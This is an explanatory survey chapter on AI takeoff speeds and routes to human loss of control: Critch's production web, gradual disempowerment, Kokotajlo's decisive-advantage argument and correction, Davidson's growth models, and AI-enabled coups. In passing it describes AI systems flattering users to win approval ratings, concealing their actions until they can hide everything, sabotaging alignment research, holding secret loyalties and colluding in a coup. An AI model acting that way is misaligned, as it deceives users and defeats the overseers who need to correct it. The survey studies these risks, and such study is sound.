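In 2023, Tom Davidson quantified a takeoff of this kind with a compute-centric model. In the model, an AI's ability depends on its effective compute, the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If the algorithms become twice as good, the same ability takes half the computation. As *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explains, better AI can automate more tasks, which raises its economic impact and attracts more investment. It also speeds up work on hardware, which makes computation cheaper. Both effects lead to better AI, which automates still more tasks.

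According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them, and to become clearly superhuman within another year. In his model, an AI counts as able to do a job if it is clever enough in principle. Companies would still have to adapt it to each job, so the economic effects might lag. If they did, AI could go from 20% to 100% in three years without the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's test requires. Kokotajlo has argued that people would probably pass the point of no return before economic growth sped up, which would make output a poor warning signal.

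The model is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth published an analysis of whether AI could keep improving its own software even if the supply of chips stopped growing. Forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project have also built newer takeoff models.

### Would people change course in time?

Many researchers conclude that a gradual takeoff would be safer because it gives people warnings. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the strongest version of this argument that its authors could build, which they found better than they had expected. They also describe it as the view of people at OpenAI. Christiano agrees that slower is safer, but he questions the assumption that people will act on the warnings.

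Competition is one reason people might not act. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the European conquest of North America. Native leaders often understood that Europeans threatened their independence, but a leader who was losing a war would invite the British to help, and the other side had to make a deal with the French. Each choice made sense at the time, and after enough of them the whole country belonged to Europeans. The United States and China could similarly hand over one area after another to AI, including their armies, while putting off the question of whether the AI was trustworthy. The post adds that people wouldn't know for sure which AIs were misaligned.

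People might also wait too long to undo the handover. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to undo it, because they would have no other way to run things and the AI systems could stop them. By then, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that didn't want to go back. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says the most likely danger is a world in which very few people understand the most important fields, rather than an AI that schemes to outmanoeuvre humans. Warnings about those fields would be of little use to people who didn't understand them.

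Warnings may also be less useful than the objection assumes. Christiano says that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and without one they may not pay for an expensive solution. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would probably wait until it could hide everything. He also thinks clear warnings achieve less than people hope. Covid was an obvious emergency, he says, and governments still didn't rush to build more vaccine factories.

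An incident from 2025 gives some support to both sides. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. The company's tests had looked good, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. This is a small-scale version of part one of *What failure looks like*, since users' approval no longer matched how helpful the model was. But people noticed within days because flattery is easy to recognise, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A flaw in the design of an automated factory would be harder to spot. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery before later releases, which is sensible but works only for problems people already know how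 to look for.

A slow takeoff does allow some remedies that a sudden one would not. Astral Codex Ten describes a proposed amnesty that would give a misaligned AI some of what it wants if it admits to being misaligned. An AI that could take over the world on its own would have no use for the offer, but a weaker one that could otherwise only work under close supervision might accept it. Researchers could then find out what had gone wrong in its training. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break the deal, because an AI has no legal rights and the public might refuse to let a system that had admitted to being misaligned keep running in a data centre.

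## Loss of control with no strike and no single culprit

In Christiano's stories, people lose control because AI systems pursue something other than what their owners intended. Andrew Critch worries more about competition between the owners. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is to blame.

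### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language understanding with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build assistants that study a firm's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff, and it soon replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives. Firms that keep slower human managers fall behind.

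The most automated firms close deals faster than others, so they trade more and more with one another. Together they supply materials, buildings, electricity and robots that can make almost anything, and eventually they need nothing from other companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

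Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records that would show what the firms are doing. Competition law doesn't help because it targets harm to consumers, and the firms are selling people plenty of goods at very low prices. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content.

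By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can survive.

In a second version of Critch's story, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, some banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or become less important. People ask their governments to shut the firms down, but that would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All three versions end the same way, as does his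 much faster Flash Economy story.

He uses the term robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) for a process that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still arrives. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

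In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A company that refuses to automate loses business to one that does, so it hardly matters which company refuses. Critch says people could describe the disaster as the combined result of many agents' actions or as the result of competitive pressure. Both descriptions could be true, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every AI a strong aversion to harming humanity, and the second suggests reducing the pressure, for example through agreements between companies. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He also thinks some of these processes could be good. For example, he supports a proposal to have organisations compete to find better ways of regulating AI.

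This scenario requires AI that can do nearly every job in an economy, including running factories and improving its own software. But these abilities could arrive over many years and in almost any order, and no system has to get far ahead of the others or have a secret plan.

Steady AI progress could still change the economy suddenly. In a theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. But if an industry has already split into all-machine firms and all-human firms, the human firms can all disappear at once when AI production becomes cheaper. Critch's story resembles this second case, because his automated firms trade mostly with one another.

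### Why would the shareholders let it happen?

In the discussion under the post, Christiano asked why the firms would stop working for their owners. Critch describes each firm's goal loosely as maximizing production. But a firm whose AI did what the shareholders wanted could automate, trade with other automated firms, produce just as much, and pass the proceeds on to its shareholders, who would want food and air. If drinking water ran short, such an AI would work as hard to secure it as it did to secure electricity for the factories. It would also warn the board of a coming disaster. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story were misaligned and that Critch hadn't explained why.

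Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. Suppose a company's board regularly meets with its AI chief executive to check that the AI's decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit, and competition law can make such agreements difficult. Small imperfections also add up. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make a wrong one in a million decisions.

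Christiano thought this example supported his view. He said that an AI is misaligned if it keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants, and that preventing this is a central aim of alignment research, as is preventing an AI from refusing to return its owner's property. Another participant suggested that they might disagree about how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team could correct the AI's aims in a couple of days, an AI that had skipped a few checks would be only slightly misaligned. If checking the AI took a large fraction of the effort of training it, the problem would be much closer to the one Christiano had in mind.

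They also disagreed about how much a company would gain by ignoring human needs. Christiano thought it would gain very little. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% on average and one person saves only 95%. By his estimate, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The economy would double about thirteen times, and someone who lost 4% of their share each time would still have nearly 60% of it at the end. Looking after people might cost even less, so a company that did it would not quickly lose to one that didn't.

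Critch expected a bigger advantage in the early years. He imagined two countries whose cultures both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture puts efficiency first and makes its country richer, and the other country allows a similar subculture so that it can keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders. Christiano asked why the subculture would beat people who cared about human welfare and also invested for the future. Critch replied that such people would often find it easiest to invest in the subculture or copy it. He also thought that organisations with a simple shared goal, such as producing more, would cooperate more easily than those with complicated human goals. Christiano doubted this, saying that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one for free would lose out to an American rival that sold them.

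Carl Shulman added that governments would step in. In 2021 the American economy produced more than $20 trillion and China's more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. Governments that powerful already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. Only a handful of governments would have to agree on a response, just as a handful have so far managed to avoid a nuclear war. He thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

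Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would keep giving up control and safety until humans died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. By 2024 he had become more pessimistic, giving a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. These are personal estimates, and other people in the debate put the chance much lower.

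Christiano seems right that the story as written involves misaligned AI, since a firm that lets its shareholders suffocate isn't serving them. But Critch's point about competition still holds. Shulman himself said that competition is the main reason people would give badly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. In practice, Critch and Christiano disagree about what new researchers should work on. Critch wants more of them to study how companies and countries could reach agreements, and Christiano thinks they would usually do more good by making each AI do what its owner wants.

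### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as AI, meaning how well they satisfy what people want. They argue that economies, states and cultures do this fairly well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. If AI did the work instead, institutions could drift away from what people want even if nobody intended it.

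The economy is the clearest case. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a customer's coffee to earn money, and the customer can pay for it because somebody pays for the customer's work too. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If machines did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers. Companies would keep replacing people because AI is easy to copy, needs no sleep and isn't owed a minimum wage. Young people would have less reason to learn skills that machines might soon have, which would make young workers easier to replace.

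Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the police and the courts. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its citizens badly enough risks a revolution. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could become similar. It could also use AI for surveillance and policing, and to stop protests before they had any effect.

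Their less familiar argument is about culture. They compare ideas to organisms that have always needed human hosts. An idea that badly harms the people who hold it eventually runs out of hosts, which limits the damage. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to hold it. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Users found they could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems with a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

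Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one of these institutions fails people, it can also influence the others that people might hope to use to fix it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape the law and public opinion. AI companies could use their profits to oppose regulation, and the weaker rules would then bring them more profit.

Some remedies would also move the problem to another institution. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would rely on the government's payments and it would no longer rely on their taxes. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would have more power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct control would help only if AI hadn't already distorted what they believed.

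The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but have less and less say over what happens. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AI systems can outbid them for land and fuel. As with the production web, neither outcome requires a sudden jump in ability, a leading system or an AI that seeks power. But AI must eventually be better value than people in almost every role, including those in government and the army. If AI could do only half of all jobs, people would still be needed for the other half and would keep some bargaining power.

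### Would people really lose everything?

Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff appeared in the previous section, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but thinks a small group of humans would be in charge unless AI were misaligned. He argues that if people no longer earned wages, the income would go to the machines' human owners. Even if AIs earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

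Jan Kulveit replied that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. Property rights depend on government enforcement, so owners would rely heavily on the institution that he expects to drift. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. Officials still collect the money in the king's name, but the monarch has lost almost all say in how they use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses a similar example from Beren Millidge, in which English landowners held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

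One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and opponents overthrew James II. On this reading, the closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by the peaceful surrender of other governments, which resembles the older stories of AI takeover much more than a slow loss of influence.

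Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whom a government's AI would serve. Davidson finds it hard to see how a president or the head of an AI company could lose power if their AI gave them honest advice. Kulveit expects these systems to serve the institution instead of the person in charge of it, with officials mostly approving what the AI proposes. He thinks citizens and the rest of the state would fight an AI that served the president personally, because it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't see the danger and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its citizens. Kulveit's examples don't really answer this, because they show people losing control of an institution but not an institution turning against everyone.

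Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. If enough leaders made that choice, the others would have to make similar ones to keep up. This would require only selfish leaders and strong competition, not a dishonest AI.

A slow process also gives people time to respond, and Davidson thinks they could use AI to help. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of fast AI researchers working on the problem would either largely solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work. If they were sabotaging it, the danger would come from AI seeking power, which is the more familiar worry.

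Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival regions, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. In this scenario, the most profitable AI to use spends some of its time on pointless projects of its own. People who use it adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as that an AI has a right to make paperclips if it wants to, or that nobody should care what happens in twenty years. They prefer AI that doesn't warn them, and they treat anyone who does warn them as a threat to their status. Those who still want the truth use less AI and own a smaller share of the economy every year. People keep their property and their votes but stop wanting to use them to change anything.

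In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, whose scenario involves many smaller harms that add up, underestimate how much people would resist. The feedback loops in their scenarios only ever make matters worse, he argues, and leave out protest, political movements and open conflict, which new technologies have often provoked. He thinks the biggest upheaval might come from people's reactions to the prospect of powerful AI, possibly before it exists. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because they could fight and lose, especially against a government with automated police.

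Some legal scholars also think the remedy is political. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), they propose the A-corp, a kind of company through which AI agents could do business under a human owner. They consider the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, and answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case and people will still be able to vote, tax and regulate. They also expect a human owner to object if the AI spent the company's money on its own aims. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting and regulation could themselves weaken.

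Not everyone agrees that a peaceful loss of power would be bad. When Kulveit (2025) announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett compared such a loss to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. But aristocrats lost power to other people, and their descendants could still vote, work and own businesses. The comparison depends on whether AIs would deserve a similar place in society and whether they would leave humans a place like the one those descendants had.

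### What the economic figures show

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to track the loss of human influence, such as the share of output that goes to AI, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much popular content people still create. For governments, they suggest measuring how complex laws have become and how much effect democratic decisions have. They don't report results for any of these measures. The main economic figure they give is labour's share of American output, which they say has stayed close to 60% for over a century.

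Labour's share looks less stable in other data. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports that a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak, enough to take a share of 60% down to about 49%. It attributes the fall to globalisation and earlier automation, followed by the growth of a few very successful firms. If so, labour's share can fall by almost a fifth before AI has much effect, and a further fall wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

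A falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer either. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) presents a model in which the labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share but raises wages. The paper estimates that further automation would now raise average wages, although inequality would grow. This is compatible with gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues also show a possible path on which wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages over the next few years would fit both their account and a much more hopeful one.

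Employment forecasts so far suggest that work will change more than it disappears. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) describes people moving towards supervising AI, judging its results and overruling it when necessary. The boards in Critch's scenario give up these jobs when the checks start to slow them down, so the number of supervisors would reveal little about human control unless they could still change a decision.

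*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Relying on AI or letting it decide for a while is not enough. A company could test whether people can still take back control by running without its AI managers for a month, and a government could do the same with an automated tax office. If these tests became more expensive every year and eventually impossible, that would be much stronger evidence for gradual disempowerment than a fall in labour's share.

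## Slow takeoff with a single winner: Daniel Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Christiano and Critch both expect many projects to share the gains of a slow takeoff. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project might still gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it used that advantage. He accepted a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more. Less than two years later he decided that a key step in the argument was wrong.

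### Thirty years becomes three

Kokotajlo begins with military history. He compares military strength using chess's Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane facing planes thirty years older could shoot down as many as its ammunition allowed. He concludes that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. No country did so, because its rivals were never that far behind.

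If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a project should need a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the atomic bomb, even though it had spies inside the American project.

Kokotajlo argues that one project can lead without inventing faster than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project can use every public idea plus its own secret ones. If the world has published 1,000 ideas, a leader with 50 secret ideas can use 1,050, and a rival with 20 can use 1,020. The leader is ahead even though it discovered only a small part of what it uses.

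To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its secrets and do without the income from selling them. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, because they would still depend on humans. He also thought investors would wait, because Google's parent company was already covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company.

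Christiano doubted the part about money, because in an economy growing that fast, projects that sold their technology would soon have far more to spend than one that relied on its savings. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid this problem by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project.

His example is also weaker than he made it look. In it, the leader starts a year ahead and leaks reduce the lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year test, the six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

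### Ideas and calendar time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo explained that his more serious mistake was confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose the front-runner has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, it needs three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 a year and needs only 0.3 years, or about sixteen weeks. The front-runner is still 90 ideas ahead, but its lead in time has shrunk by 90%. Kokotajlo had assumed that a project three years ahead at the start of a takeoff could stay about three years ahead as progress sped up.

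Faster progress reduces the lead a project needs in years, but not in ideas. A thirty-year lead at 30 ideas a year is 900 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at 300 a year. A project with 90 secret ideas has a tenth of what it needs in both cases. Kokotajlo says that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

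He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project hoards all its ideas, each car depends on its own engine. If both cars gain 3 metres per second every second, the first is 31.5 metres ahead five seconds after it sets off, and 103.5 metres ahead eight seconds later. The distance between them has more than tripled, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

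Now suppose the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leader's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows only a little, and since both are soon going much faster, the second car covers it in much less time.

His model can be used to estimate how much the lead shrinks in time. A project's rate of discovery is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and only ideas found in-house widen the gap. If the leader finds a constant share *s* of its new ideas in-house, and overall progress becomes *k* times faster, its lead in ideas grows by a factor of about *k* to the power *s*. In the table, the lead starts at 90 ideas, or three years, and progress becomes ten times faster.

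| Share of the leader's new ideas found in-house | Lead in ideas afterwards | Lead in time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 113 | About 4.5 months |
| 30% | About 180 | About 7 months |
| 100% | 900 | 3 years |

A leader reaches the 900 ideas it needs only if it finds all of them itself. The original argument therefore works if everyone hoards their ideas, but Kokotajlo had described a world in which the leading companies kept using public research.

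One reader thought this changed the time margins but not the main claim. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because faster progress shrinks the lead when many projects contribute to that progress. Another reader suggested that leaks would speed up less than research, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

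### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still thought that a thirty-year lead had once been decisive and that the lead a project needs shrinks as progress speeds up. He also noticed that Christiano agreed with him about large countries. Christiano thought a major power could well pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

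A company would have much further to go. As one commenter pointed out, a project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about seventeen times, while everyone else stood still, to become as big as the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones without matching their size. He was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that went to war with it. Usually, the company's own AIs would have taken over the company first.

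He also suggested that takeoff might be uneven, with one company initially doing about 30% of the strategically important research. He thought that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage, but by the table's figures it wouldn't be, because a leader that finds 30% of its ideas in-house ends up with 180 of the 900 it needs. The leader would need something more, such as a larger head start or gaining its rivals' best researchers. It could also come to rely less on public research as its own AIs did more of the work, which would move it towards the bottom row.

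One commenter disputed the thirty-year rule itself, arguing that if Germany in 1939 had suddenly found itself in 1910, its ability to make war would have collapsed. Its army depended on fuel, steel and munitions that it couldn't get from the world of 1910, and tsarist Russia couldn't have supplied it as the Soviet Union did until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the factories there. The commenter replied that those factories couldn't have made enough fuel or steel, so the tanks would have run out of petrol after they arrived. Kokotajlo admitted he might be wrong.

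Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, offers a better example in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army. But the coalition had modern industry behind it, which Germany would have lacked in 1910. A company whose AI designed extraordinary weapons would be in Germany's position if it still had to buy its chips, electricity and machine tools from others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) makes the related point that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail.

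By the time of the review, Kokotajlo was thinking less about decisive advantages and more about points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a takeover. He then found a version of part 2 of *What failure looks like* the most plausible catastrophe, though he pictured the AI systems deliberately joining together in a coup. This put him much closer to Christiano than he had been in his 2019 post.

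### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson has since explored how one country could dominate without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he asks what would happen if AI made economic growth speed up continually. Today countries grow roughly exponentially, so if two economies grow at the same rate and one is twice as large, it stays twice as large. If machines did all the work, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce still more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

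Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Take two countries with outputs of 200 and 100, and let k be 0.0001 a year. After 25 years their outputs are 400 and 133, and after 40 years they are 1,000 and 167. The larger country began twice as big and is now six times as big. The equation reaches infinity after 50 years, which no real economy could do, but the gap opens long before that.

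Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent this, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. During the Industrial Revolution Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

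The objection that worries Davidson most is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. A country that wanted to outgrow the rest would have to stop its companies from selling products that foreigners could take apart, and the companies would lose a lot of money. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with foreign workers and factories, so many of the new robots would probably be built abroad. He thinks the leading country could probably do it, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when some economies pulled away from the rest, and describes a plan for American dominance that relies partly on exporting the technology. Exports would bring in money and influence, but they would also help other countries copy it.

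Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if one country was progressing at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to work out how its products were made, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and might be able to buy it from the leading country. They eventually agreed that much depends on how soon other countries get comparable AI.

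Kokotajlo thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow everyone if it reached superintelligence six months early and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But he was assuming a takeoff as quick as the one in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, and a leader that did most of the important research itself. His argument supports a single winner under those conditions, but it doesn't restore the 2019 argument about a slow takeoff that many projects share.

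A single company would find it harder. Davidson estimates that it would have to own more than half of the world's productive physical capital, which means more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world has. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month. He had guessed that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. He later accepted that much better AI might speed this up, but he would still bet against the company.

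Even an enormous economy might not allow one country to rule the others. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but thought such a large lead would eventually produce technology that could destroy a rival's weapons before it used them. That would again involve something like a decisive strike, or at least a credible threat of one.

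### How often a slow lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models how a temporary lead could become permanent. Two blocs compete, and the model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Wider use gives a bloc more experience, which improves its AI, and better AI encourages wider use. Left alone, each gap would close as the follower copied and caught up. When hardware isn't scarce, the lead grows anyway if

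βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. The other two terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would close at 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead keeps growing even though AI never improves itself. Those values of β and ρ are near the top of the range he considers, and he says that nobody has measured either.

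Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 1,942 of those, a lead in AI quality widened by itself, which is how he represents an intelligence explosion. In the other 82, about 4%, the income gap grew through wider use or through spending income on more hardware.

The 4% isn't a forecast, because it depends on the values he allowed. More than 60% of the range he chose for AI quality makes a lead widen by itself. Even so, only about 5% of the runs without this effect reached a hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80% of the runs with it. In the model, a slow lead can become permanent, but it rarely grows to a hundredfold unless AI also speeds up its own improvement. The runs with an intelligence explosion still took about ten years on average to reach that gap.

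The follower also has a much better chance of stopping the slower kind of lead. Sytsma tested a medium-strength package of measures, such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of hardware. When the follower acted once the leader's income was five times its own, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the runs without an intelligence explosion and 6.2% of those with one. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI reliably does what its owners want, so it can't show whether the leading bloc's people would still be in charge.

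A small group could also take over a country that was already ahead, which is close to Kokotajlo's idea of companies capturing governments. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. People can refuse to join a coup, but AI workers could be loyal to one leader or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and only a few people might have access to the most dangerous abilities. Davidson thinks such a group might then try to outgrow everyone else by blocking exports and accepting slower growth for a while, which he doubts a democracy would do.

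## Fast growth through AI services with no unified agent: Eric Drexler's view

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become better than people at almost every task, possibly very quickly, without any one system being good at everything or rewriting itself. He questions the assumption, made in most arguments about which project will win, that the front-runner has a single AI with goals of its own. He wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and several parts of it respond directly to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

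### What a service is

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, typically delivering a limited result with limited time and resources. His main example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. To translate a chemistry book well, the system should know a lot of chemistry, and one day it might know more about the world than any person does. It would use all of that knowledge to translate. Gathering money or resisting a shutdown would only slow the work down, so training for quick and accurate translation gives the system no reason to do either.

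In his 2018 London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes an AI translator as a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. He doesn't count it as an agent, a word he uses for systems that plan, pursue goals and act in the world, such as self-driving cars. He expects many useful services to be agents of this kind. A self-driving car's goal ends when the passenger arrives. He sees no need for the kind of agent in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios, which has open-ended goals and keeps rebuilding itself.

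In Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), services also build new services when no existing service can do a task. He says comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays in AGI, because general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and a collection of services can have this ability even if no single service does.

The model relies on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. A human brain does both, but AI developers usually separate them. A training process produces a program, which can then work without changing. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can still solve hard problems after a drug stops her from forming long-term memories. Similarly, a fixed program could be superhumanly good at its job without learning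 anything from doing it.

### One turn of the loop

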